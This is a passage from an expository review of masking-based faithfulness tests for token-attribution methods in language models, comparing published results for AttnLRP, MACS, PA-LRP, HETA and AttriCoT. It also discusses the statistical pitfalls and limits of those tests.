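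Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts reflect different ideas of what an explanation means, so the choice of measure needs its own justification. Some measures may also be unreliable in practice. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 evaluation measures to models that read documents. They found that several of the faithfulness measures agreed moderately or strongly, but they judged the infidelity measure unreliable.

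Areas vary widely between prompts, so the comparison should be paired, with every method tested on the same prompts and the experimenter analysing the differences. Take two methods with these invented ABPC values:

| Prompt | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
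| Average | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.028 |

Treating the two columns as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.24 to 0.30, which is too wide to show which is better. The paired differences give an interval of about 0.01 to 0.04, so A is probably slightly better. Five prompts are too few for a real test, but pairing has the same advantage with 500.

The bootstrap is a convenient way to calculate such an interval for larger samples. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the original prompts, with replacement, and recalculates the average difference. The experimenter should resample whole prompts instead of masking steps, because neighbouring points on a curve come from almost the same input. If several prompts use the same source document, resampling documents is safer.

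Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compute bootstrap intervals over five models trained with different random seeds, so the intervals show how much the result varies between training runs. On a question-answering task, signed input × gradient had a RACU of 66%, with an interval from about 39% to 90%, so a single training run could have made the method look weak or strong. With one fixed language model, the main uncertainty usually comes from the choice of prompts.

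Random rankings need repetition as well, since a single one can score well by luck. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* calculates its random baseline from two independent random orders, one for the MoRF run and one for the LeRF run. The baseline's expected score is correctly zero, but a real method's LeRF order is always the reverse of its MoRF order. If token contributions add up, the score from a random order and its reverse varies about 1.4 times as much as the score from two independent orders. Independent orders therefore make a lucky result look rarer than it is. A better check is to draw, for example, 99 random rankings per prompt, reverse each one for the LeRF run, and count how many score at least as high as the method.

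Prompts of different lengths need a common horizontal axis, such as the share of tokens masked. The experimenter should calculate the area for each prompt and then average the areas. If a 20-token prompt has an ABPC of 0.40 and a 1,000-token prompt has an ABPC of 0.10, the average over prompts is 0.25, but pooling all the masking steps gives 0.11 because the long prompt supplies 98% of them.

Even the average over prompts can mislead when the mix of prompt lengths changes. If one token causes a drop of 0.80 and the others do nothing, the highest possible ABPC is 0.53 for a five-token prompt and 0.80 for a 1,000-token prompt. Edin and colleagues found that normalisation matters more for short texts. They suggest a similar reason, that long texts contain many words the model doesn't use, which brings the raw scores and their limits closer together. Reporting results separately for short and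 long prompts shows whether a method's lead depends on length.

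## What published tests on language models have found

Most published masking tests on generative language models come from papers that introduce a new attribution method and use the test to compare it with older ones, so there are many results but few neutral comparisons. The largest of the early tests is in *AttnLRP*, and later papers have treated its version of relevance propagation as the method to outperform.

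### Next words and film reviews

The text tests in *AttnLRP* used LLaMA 2-7b on two tasks. In one, the model read the first 512 tokens of a Wikipedia article and predicted the next token. In the other, it classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For the reviews, the researchers trained only an added final layer, and the resulting model classified 93% of them correctly. They tested every method on the same 4,000 randomly chosen examples.

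The output score was the logit of the predicted token or class. The researchers masked a token by setting its whole embedding to zero, continued both the MoRF and LeRF runs until every token was masked, and calculated the area between the curves. The values after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Attribution method | How it works | Wikipedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Relevance propagation with new rules for attention | 10.93 ± 0.13 | 2.50 ± 0.05 |
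| Gradient-weighted rollout | Attention weights of all layers, weighted by gradients | 9.79 ± 0.14 | 1.61 ± 0.05 |
| CP-LRP | Relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constants | 7.85 ± 0.12 | 1.72 ± 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients along a path from a baseline | 4.05 ± 0.13 | 1.23 ± 0.05 |
| AtMan | Weakens attention to each token and measures the effect | 3.31 ± 0.15 | −0.20 ± 0.05 |
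| Grad-CAM | Attention weights of the last layer, weighted by gradients | 2.01 ± 0.15 | −0.82 ± 0.05 |
| Input × gradient | Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.18 ± 0.13 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Random | Random order | −0.07 ± 0.13 | −0.01 ± 0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input | −2.22 ± 0.14 | 0.25 ± 0.05 |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights of all layers | −3.49 ± 0.15 | −0.64 ± 0.05 |

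An area of 10.93 means that, averaged over the steps, the predicted token's logit was 10.93 higher in the LeRF run than in the MoRF run. AttnLRP's lead over the second-best method on Wikipedia is about six standard errors, even if we treat the two results as independent, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Further down the table, the order of the methods depends on the task. AtMan and Grad-CAM clearly beat a random ranking on Wikipedia but did worse than random on the reviews, while SmoothGrad did the opposite. Only attention rollout was clearly worse than random on both.

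The researchers also replaced the rules of CP-LRP with their own, one group at a time. The new rules for attention raised the area on Wikipedia from 7.85 to 9.49, and the new rules for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, raised it to 10.93. On the reviews, the area rose from 1.72 to 2.09 and then to 2.50. This comparison is better evidence for the new rules than the one with unrelated methods, because everything else stayed the same.

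The comparison also seems fairer than many, because the researchers tuned the settings of AtMan, SmoothGrad and the rollout methods on part of the data. But they left KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, out of the text tests because it takes too much compute on a large language model. It may have been the strongest competitor from outside relevance propagation, since on an image classifier it scored 4.71, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP and at most 2.60 for any other competing method in its original form.

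The test replaces tokens with zeros, which may also have helped AttnLRP, because its rule for multiplications inside the network can be derived from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Picard and colleagues showed for linear models that the best attribution method depends on what replaces the masked inputs, so a test that filled the gaps with natural text might have produced smaller differences between methods.

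For two other language models, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, the paper gives no masking curves. The researchers instead checked whether the highest-scoring token was part of the answer that people had marked in a passage. AtMan passed this check for 86% of the questions with Mixtral and 88% with Flan-T5, although it had done worse than random on the film reviews. The check measures plausibility, so the paper's only evidence of faithfulness in text comes from LLaMA 2-7b.

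### Answers that the model writes again

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* gives the most complete published protocol for regeneration. Its attribution method, the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS), scores each prompt token by multiplying together the strongest attention it receives in each layer. A token scores high only if the model attends to it strongly in every layer.

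Llama 3.1-8B answered 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. The passages averaged 169 tokens, and the prompt asked for short, simple answers. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Average each passage token's attribution over all the steps of the response, and rank the tokens.
2. Block attention to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the tokens in turn, and let the model write a new response each time.
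3. Repeat this with the lowest-ranked tokens.
4. Compute five output scores and divide each by its value with nothing masked.
5. Subtract the area under the MoRF curve from the area under the LeRF curve.

The table shows the resulting areas with 95% confidence intervals.

| Output score | AttnLRP | MACS | Attention rollout | AtMan | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.323 ± 0.022 | 0.315 ± 0.021 | 0.082 ± 0.019 | 0.055 ± 0.020 | −0.006 ± 0.011 |
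| BLEU | 0.344 ± 0.021 | 0.332 ± 0.021 | 0.089 ± 0.021 | 0.066 ± 0.022 | −0.011 ± 0.012 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.210 ± 0.019 | 0.205 ± 0.019 | 0.051 ± 0.014 | 0.036 ± 0.015 | −0.004 ± 0.009 |
| Mean logit | 0.090 ± 0.006 | 0.084 ± 0.006 | 0.028 ± 0.005 | 0.019 ± 0.006 | −0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Perplexity | −0.126 ± 0.013 | −0.118 ± 0.013 | −0.039 ± 0.009 | −0.021 ± 0.010 | −0.003 ± 0.005 |

The perplexity areas are negative because perplexity rises as the model's predictions get worse. With MACS, masking the most relevant tokens raised perplexity to an average of 1.114 times its starting value, while masking the least relevant ones left it at 0.996 times. LeRF minus MoRF is −0.118, and a more negative value is better.

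The paper describes this score as the perplexity of the generated sequence, which seems to mean the new response. If so, the score is low whenever the model assigns high probability to what it now writes, even if the answer is wrong. ROUGE-L would detect the wrong answer. The two scores could therefore disagree, but here they and the other three scores all ranked the four methods in the same order.

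That agreement is encouraging, but the five scores aren't independent confirmations because they come from the same questions and masked prompts. In the results of Chang and colleagues, by contrast, Integrated Gradients and last-layer attention swapped ranks between two output scores. Short answers leave less room for rewording, and AttnLRP and MACS are so far ahead of the other two methods that any reasonable output score would be unlikely to reverse the order.

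The test can't reliably rank the two highest-scoring methods, AttnLRP and MACS. AttnLRP is ahead by 0.008 under ROUGE-L, but each result has an uncertainty of about 0.02. The paper calls them comparable and recommends MACS because it adds less computational overhead. When the model summarised news articles, computing MACS slowed generation by 23%, compared with 53% for AttnLRP.

The separate curves show why it matters to mask in both orders. These are the areas under the ROUGE-L curves:

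| Method | MoRF (lower is better) | LeRF (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.609 | 0.932 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.619 | 0.933 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |

With MoRF alone, AtMan would rank above attention rollout, because masking its top tokens did more damage. But masking its bottom tokens also did more damage, which puts it last when both orders are counted. The same reversal occurs with all five output scores. The final difference between the two methods is small compared with its uncertainty, so it is safest to conclude that AtMan's lead under MoRF does not reflect a better ranking overall.

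AtMan's poor result is surprising because it scores tokens by weakening attention to them, which is close to how this experiment masks them. It also located the answer in the passage better than rollout did, scoring 0.315 against 0.147, where 1 is perfect. Again, the method that was better at finding the words people consider important was not more faithful.

### Relevance for a token's position

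Transformers have no built-in representation of word order, so they need separate information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that AttnLRP gives no relevance to this information. Their extension, PA-LRP, computes a relevance score for a token's position in every layer and adds the positive parts to the score for the token itself.

The tests used three versions of LLaMA 2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and a larger model, LLaMA 3-8B, without fine-tuning. LLaMA 3-8B answered multiple-choice questions and predicted the next token in Wikipedia text. The researchers masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens and reported the area under the curve of the model's output (AUAC), where higher is better, and the area under the curve of the mean squared error (AU-MSE), where lower is better.

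The paper reports each area for both "generation" and "pruning" but does not define either term. None of the tasks requires free text, so "generation" probably means building up the input from nothing, as in an insertion test, rather than having the model write a response. Some of the "generation" results are below.

| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position scores only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
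| LLaMA 2-7B, reviews | AUAC | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | AU-MSE | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, reviews | AUAC | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| | AU-MSE | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | AUAC | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | AU-MSE | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next token | AUAC | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| | AU-MSE | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

PA-LRP does better than AttnLRP in every row, but often by very little. The paper gives no error estimates, and a difference as small as that between 0.559 and 0.562 could easily be noise. It also reports no results for a random ranking, so we can't tell how close one would come to an AUAC of 0.78.

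The text of the paper overstates the results in two places. It reports that PA-LRP beats AttnLRP on every measure for the film reviews, but PA-LRP's AU-MSE is slightly worse in the pruning test on Tiny-LLaMA, at 4.082 against 4.030. The paper also reports that PA-LRP reduces AU-MSE by 51% on Tiny-LLaMA, but that is the reduction for the position scores alone. The reduction for PA-LRP is 39%.

Position scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that position carries much of the relevance. The position scores also depend on the tokens' content, however, which weakens that evidence. For LLaMA models, PA-LRP derives a token's position score from the relevance of its query and key, the two vectors that determine attention. Both vectors depend on what the token is, so the position scores and AttnLRP may rank many of the same tokens highly.

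The gain may also come partly from how PA-LRP adds up its scores. Without the step that collects positive contributions layer by layer, its AUAC on LLaMA 2-7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The published tables include no version of AttnLRP with the same positive-only sum, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from position.

### HETA and its reversed directions

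The attribution method in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines attention, the change in the next-token distribution when a token is masked, and second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. The main experiments use soft masking. An appendix adds a test that deletes whole tokens, using GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021. In the test's dataset, LongRA, the model has to predict a word related to an earlier one, such as "Tokyo" after "Japan", with distracting sentences in between.

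| Method | MoRF | LeRF | ABPC | AOPC, deletion | AOPC, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 44.0 | 40.2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| GiLOT | 43.1 | 41.3 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ReAGent | 42.6 | 41.9 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| ContextCite | 41.7 | 42.5 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Attention rollout | 41.3 | 42.9 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.8 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The paper defines MoRF as the area under the probability curve when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted first, and treats higher values as better. For LeRF, where the lowest-scoring tokens are deleted first, it treats lower values as better. Both directions are reversed for a probability curve, since deleting the most relevant tokens first should make the probability fall quickly and leave a small area. Under the definitions as written, HETA would rank worst in the table and Integrated Gradients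 best.

The columns might instead contain a discrepancy or the area over the curve, which would make the stated directions correct. ABPC would then be MoRF minus LeRF, which is 3.8 for HETA and −2.4 for Integrated Gradients, but the reported values are 0.65 and 0.35. Rescaling can't explain the mismatch, because dividing −2.4 by a positive number can't make it positive. The MoRF and LeRF columns are therefore unusable without the underlying curves, and the ABPC column is doubtful.

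The two AOPC columns at least have plausible directions. HETA leads GiLOT, a method based on optimal transport, by only 0.01 and 0.02 in them. The paper reports a standard deviation of less than 0.04 over three runs, so the lead may not be real. In a separate test on GPT-J, a faster version of HETA lost 0.02 of AOPC, as much as the larger of the two leads. The gap between methods looks far larger in the soft-masking results on the same model and dataset, where HETA scores 10.3 and ReAGent scores 1.68.

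### Steps in a chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ask which earlier steps made each later step likely. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the reasoning into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, records the change in the log-probability of every later unit, and fits a linear model to these changes. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units, because a single run gives the log-probabilities of all later units.

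The test removes up to 20% of the units before a given step, starting with the most relevant, and measures how far the log-probability of that step drops. It then averages the curves of these drops over all the steps in a response. A larger area means a larger drop, which is better. These results are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and include standard errors.

| Source of the ranking | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
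|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 ± 2.2 | 216.7 ± 1.8 | 138.6 ± 1.1 | 166.6 ± 1.5 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 ± 2.2 | 181.8 ± 1.7 | 123.4 ± 1.2 | 161.3 ± 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked to rank the units | 135.8 ± 1.5 | 142.6 ± 1.5 | 62.1 ± 0.7 | 72.1 ± 0.9 |
| The same model, asked to rank the units | 107.3 ± 1.8 | 117.8 ± 1.6 | 60.4 ± 0.7 | 50.5 ± 0.7 |

Thought Anchors, the closest competing method, also masks one sentence at a time, but measures the KL divergence between the predictions before and after masking. AttriCoT led it by 3% to 19% on these problems. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, AttriCoT led by less than 4% for three models and was slightly behind for Qwen3-8B, at 291.7 against 292.4.

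Part of AttriCoT's advantage follows from the design of the test. In its basic form, AttriCoT scores a unit by essentially the drop in log-probability after removing it, which is also what the first step of the test measures. Its top-ranked unit is therefore bound to do well at that step. Later steps are a more demanding check because several units can contain the same information.

KL divergence also has no sign, so Thought Anchors can rank a sentence high even if it made the next step less likely. Removing that sentence raises the log-probability, which counts against the method. AttriCoT's signed scores avoid this problem. The comparison may therefore favour the method whose score matches the test, an effect Monteiro Paes and colleagues found when they tested rankings with different output scores.

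Asking a model which of its own steps mattered worked poorly. Even with a worked example in the prompt, the resulting rankings scored less than half as high as AttriCoT's for three of the four models. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better than the models themselves in every column, but scored well below the methods that removed units. The table has no random ranking for comparison, so it doesn't show whether an area of 50 or 60 is better than chance.

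### A comparison with seven prompts

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* covers more models than any of the other tests but uses only seven prompts. Its attribution score is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the response $r$ given the full prompt $p$, and the denominator is its average probability over all the tokens that could have stood at position $i$:

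$$A_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid p)}{\sum_v p(r \mid p_{i \to v})\; p(v \mid p_{-i})}$$

Here $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$, and $p_{-i}$ is the prompt with that position left open. A language model doesn't directly provide the second factor in the sum, because it predicts each token only from the ones before it. The paper computes this factor with Bayes' rule from the probabilities of the complete prompts, which avoids using an arbitrary mask token.

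Seven prompts are too few to compare attribution methods with much confidence. If two methods were equally good, one would still win on all seven prompts 1 time in 64 and on at least six 1 time in 8, so a score of six to one would be weak evidence. Testing more models on the same prompts helps less than adding prompts, because an unusual prompt can affect every model in the same way.

### Which methods do well

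Relevance propagation has the best record. AttnLRP came first in the paper that introduced it, and it matched MACS in a test by other researchers, who used a newer model, different masking and a different output score. The second result is more convincing because those researchers had no reason to favour AttnLRP. PA-LRP's small lead over AttnLRP is less certain.

Attention rollout did poorly in all three tests that included it. Attention can still be useful for attribution, since MACS and gradient-weighted rollout both use it and did well. Results for perturbation methods also varied widely. AtMan did badly with regenerated answers, while AttriCoT usually came first in a test that closely resembles its own procedure. Integrated Gradients ranked in the middle of one table and at the bottom of another.

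The large differences are between good and poor methods. Differences among the leading methods are often too small to matter or are reported without a usable error estimate. The available estimates also measure different things. *AttnLRP* and Wei and colleagues report standard errors over examples, while *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* reports 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports the variation between three runs, which is weak evidence of how the methods would do on other prompts.

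Each of these papers introduces an attribution method and evaluates it with a test chosen by the same researchers. The same is true of the methods by Chang and colleagues and Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and of CAGE. The new method usually scores best. This can happen without any unfairness, because researchers tend to publish methods that work and to measure the property they set out to improve. But they also know their own method best and can choose which methods to compare it with. Neither HETA's deletion test nor AttriCoT's test includes relevance propagation, so we don't know whether either method would beat AttnLRP.

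### Why the areas don't belong in one table

The tests differ in almost every choice that affects the area.

| Test | Output score | Masking | Share masked | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AttnLRP* | Logit | Zeroed embeddings | Up to 100% of tokens | Both |
| *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* | Five scores, relative to the unmasked prompt | Blocked attention | Up to 20% of the passage | Both |
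| Bakish and colleagues | Model output and squared error | Not specified | 10% to 90% of tokens | "Generation" and "pruning" |
| *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* | Probability | Deletion | Not specified | Both |
| Wei and colleagues | Log-probability of a reasoning step | Deletion | Up to 20% of earlier units | MoRF only |

AttnLRP's area varies with the dataset and the metric. With the same model and masking, it is 10.93 for Wikipedia and 2.50 for film reviews. In the test with regenerated answers, it is 0.344 under BLEU, 0.090 under the mean logit and −0.126 under perplexity. The attribution method is the same each time, so these differences are not evidence that it became more or less faithful.

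Normalisation wouldn't make the areas comparable either. Comparing the order of methods that appear in several tests is safer, though imperfect. AttnLRP ranks above AtMan and attention rollout on Wikipedia, on film reviews and with regenerated answers. AtMan ranks above rollout in the first two tests and slightly below it in the third. The reason for that change is unclear from the published results, because the model, the task, the output score and the masking all changed at once.

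## When a high score does not show a faithful explanation

A large ABPC shows that masking the top-ranked tokens changed the output more than masking the bottom-ranked ones did. Most people read an attribution to learn which tokens the model used to produce its response, which is a slightly different question. A ranking that doesn't describe what the model did can still score high, and an accurate one can score zero.

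### When either of two tokens is enough

Suppose a prompt has four tokens. Either A or B alone is enough for the answer, and C and D are filler. The output score stays at 0.9 until the test has masked both A and B, and then drops to 0.1.

| Ranking | MoRF scores | LeRF scores | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.32 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.16 |
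| A, C, D, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |

Now suppose the model uses only A when both are present, and uses B only when A is missing. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to A and none to the other three tokens. Those three tie, so the area depends on how the software breaks the tie. It is 0.32 if B comes second and 0 if B comes last, with an average of 0.16 over all possible orders. A method that divides the credit equally between A and B always scores 0.32, although it is wrong about what the model did.

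Occlusion does worse than either, because masking any one token changes nothing, so all four scores are zero. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", where no single adjective matters to the predicted sentiment.

Prompts to language models often contain repeated information. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, list restated instructions, overlapping retrieved passages and earlier turns of a conversation. Models can also write plausible text from what they learned in training, so when Rezaee and colleagues removed the sentences that an attribution method had selected, the damage was limited whichever method they used.

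It isn't obvious whether the problem here is with the test or with the notion of faithfulness. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses the same puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would have shattered it. If an effect can't happen without its cause, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Yet if Suzy's rock arrives first, it clearly broke the bottle. When the model uses only A, A is like Suzy's rock and B is like Billy's.

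Mueller nevertheless keeps the counterfactual approach, since researchers can intervene freely on a neural network. Mueller suggests removing components in combination, and also adding a component where it is absent. Masking in both orders does some of this. The LeRF run eventually leaves A alone in the prompt, which shows that A is sufficient. But neither run shows whether the model used A or B when it had both. Mueller was writing about components inside a network, and noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes of this kind in large language models, where the effects of several components often add up. Redundant causes seem more likely in a prompt that states a fact twice.

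One can also defend the test by defining faithfulness more narrowly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Giving all the credit to A then fails, because it predicts a drop of 0.8 when the experimenter masks A alone, and there is no drop. But if the predicted drop is the sum of the masked tokens' scores, no other scores do well either. The best choice, 0.27 each for A and B, is still wrong by 0.27 whether the experimenter masks one token or both.

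I think splitting the notion of faithfulness in two matters more than repairing the test. The token the model used here differs from the tokens it needed, and masking prompt tokens tests only which ones it needed.

Sengupta and colleagues propose a score that credits each part of the context only with information the rest does not supply. They compare it to asking several people the way to a café. If the second person repeats the first one's directions, they argue, the first should get the credit and the second almost none. But their formula gives zero to both copies of a repeated sentence, so an essential sentence that appears twice would rank no higher than filler. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the original scores unchanged, which can't be right if copying a sentence reduces its score to zero.

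Madsen, Reddy and Chandar recompute the attribution after every masking step, which avoids the problem of redundant tokens. If tokens A and B carry the same information, B moves to the top of the ranking once A is masked. But the test then evaluates a series of explanations for increasingly masked prompts, and the user saw only the first explanation.

### Masking as an attack on the model

A steep curve can also come from a fragile model. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) tested eight text classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa model for each of four datasets. They ranked each text's tokens with Integrated Gradients and replaced them with an unknown-word token, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens masked by that point. A text whose class never changes contributes zero.

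| Dataset | F1 score, BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Class never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

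On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classify about equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. Crothers and colleagues point out that about 91% of these comments are inoffensive, and that deleting words from an inoffensive comment will hardly ever make it toxic. RoBERTa scores low because it keeps giving the right answer when words are masked, so the gap does not show that BERT is easier to explain.

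Masking also resembles an adversarial attack, a small change to the input that flips a model's prediction without changing the correct answer. In one news item about a Venezuelan recall vote, an attack replaced "vote" with "election" and the classifier switched from world news to business. Masking "vote" had the same effect. Training the models to resist attacks didn't consistently raise or lower fidelity. For BERT on ordinary Civil Comments, fidelity rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack used in training.

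Crothers and colleagues therefore prefer the name "sensitivity to iterative masking". They advise against using such scores to compare models but still consider them meaningful for comparing explanations of one model. Their own experiment stops masking when the predicted class changes, which especially penalizes robust models. Area-based scores have a related problem, because the model's output can be erratic when most of the text is masked. In one film review, masking the three top-ranked words of "The beautiful images and solemn words" lowered the probability of a positive review to 72%. Also masking "The" and "and", which left only "words", raised it to 95%.

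If masking "vote" flips a prediction, a ranking with "vote" at the top may well be faithful, and the problem is in the model. It is harder to judge a ranking that scores well because of the pattern of gaps it makes. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked ImageNet pixels in MoRF order and found that a random order initially lowered the classifier's score faster than Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM highlights solid patches, while a random order leaves isolated holes, which seem to disturb the classifier more. To separate the two effects, they masked a random selection of the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. This did more damage than either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one, so both the location of the pixels and their scatter mattered. When Song and colleagues retrained the classifier, solid blocks did more damage than scattered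 holes, so a heatmap's shape alone can raise or lower its score.

### Searching for the order that scores best

The area depends only on the masking order, so one can search for the order that maximises it and present that order as the explanation. Zhou and Shah did this with beam search for a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews, maximising average comprehensiveness minus average sufficiency, which equals ABPC. In another test, they gave the training texts random labels, inserted or replaced words according to the label, and trained new models, which could do well only by using those words. The last three columns show what share of these planted words each method ranked at the top.

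| Method | ABPC | Sentences planted in both classes | Sentences planted in one class | Words replaced in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
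| Random | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The search scores much higher on ABPC than the other methods, as expected. Its simplest version, which keeps only one partial order at a time, reached 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per text, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

Zhou and Shah ask why, if the metric represents the quality of an explanation, anyone would use a method other than searching for the explanation that scores best. If faithfulness simply means that masking tokens in the ranked order has the largest effect, the search result is the most faithful explanation available, and LIME is a less direct method that produces a worse one. They generalise this into a duality in which every metric defines a best explanation and every explanation method defines a metric on which it scores best. For example, LIME would score best if rankings were scored by their distance from LIME's.

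The other view treats the area as a proxy for something we can't observe. By Goodhart's law, a high score is then evidence of faithfulness only as long as nobody has optimized for the score. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this problem. Their search also changed the predicted class with the fewest deletions, 25.2% of the words compared with 28.1% for LIME. It kept its lead when they added random noise to the ranks, which should have removed the lead if the order relied on lucky combinations of gaps. But both checks also delete words, so they are similar to the score the search optimized.

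The planted words are a more independent test, and the results on them are mixed. The search found more planted words than any other method when only one class had planted sentences. When both classes had them, plain gradients did slightly better, though their ABPC was less than a third of the search's. Zhou and Shah explain that deleting the sentence that marks one class doesn't create the sentence that marks the other, so the prediction may hardly change. The ABPC values come from a different model than the planted tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, these results make it hard to equate ABPC with faithfulness.

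Møller and colleagues trained an explainer for image classifiers directly on the target. Their network, Ra-NEM, uses the classifier's internal activity to predict a ranking of the pixels. During training, it learns to rank them so that the top pixels alone preserve the classifier's output, and the number of pixels kept is chosen at random each time. Once trained, it explains a new image in 0.004 seconds.

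Across four classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on insertion minus deletion, ahead of eight other methods. It ranked first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind the leader. Møller and colleagues defend their target by noting that they trained with three kinds of replacement and that the ranking of the methods they compared was the same under all three. This answers the concern about overfitting to one kind of masking, but not the concern about masking itself.

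*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes the general objection that perturbation metrics mostly measure how similar an explanation method is to the metric, which is assumed to be the truth. In the four-token example, a search would always place A and B at the top and score 0.32, whether the model used A, B or both. I would use such a method to find out what the output depends on under masking, but I would not count its area as evidence that it explains the model better than other methods do.

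### Picking the settings that favour a method

An experimenter can also get a good score without changing the explanation. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how much freedom an experimenter has in setting up a MoRF test on images. They allowed three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and a choice of whether to normalise the attribution scores. All 18 combinations drew on common practice. For each of three attribution methods, they looked for the combination that most favoured it over the other two. These are the areas for a set of chest X-rays, where lower is better.

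| Settings | Relevance propagation | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour relevance propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Any of the three methods can come first depending on the setting, and a paper that reported only one row of these results would look ordinary. On ImageNet, gradients came first under every setting reported.

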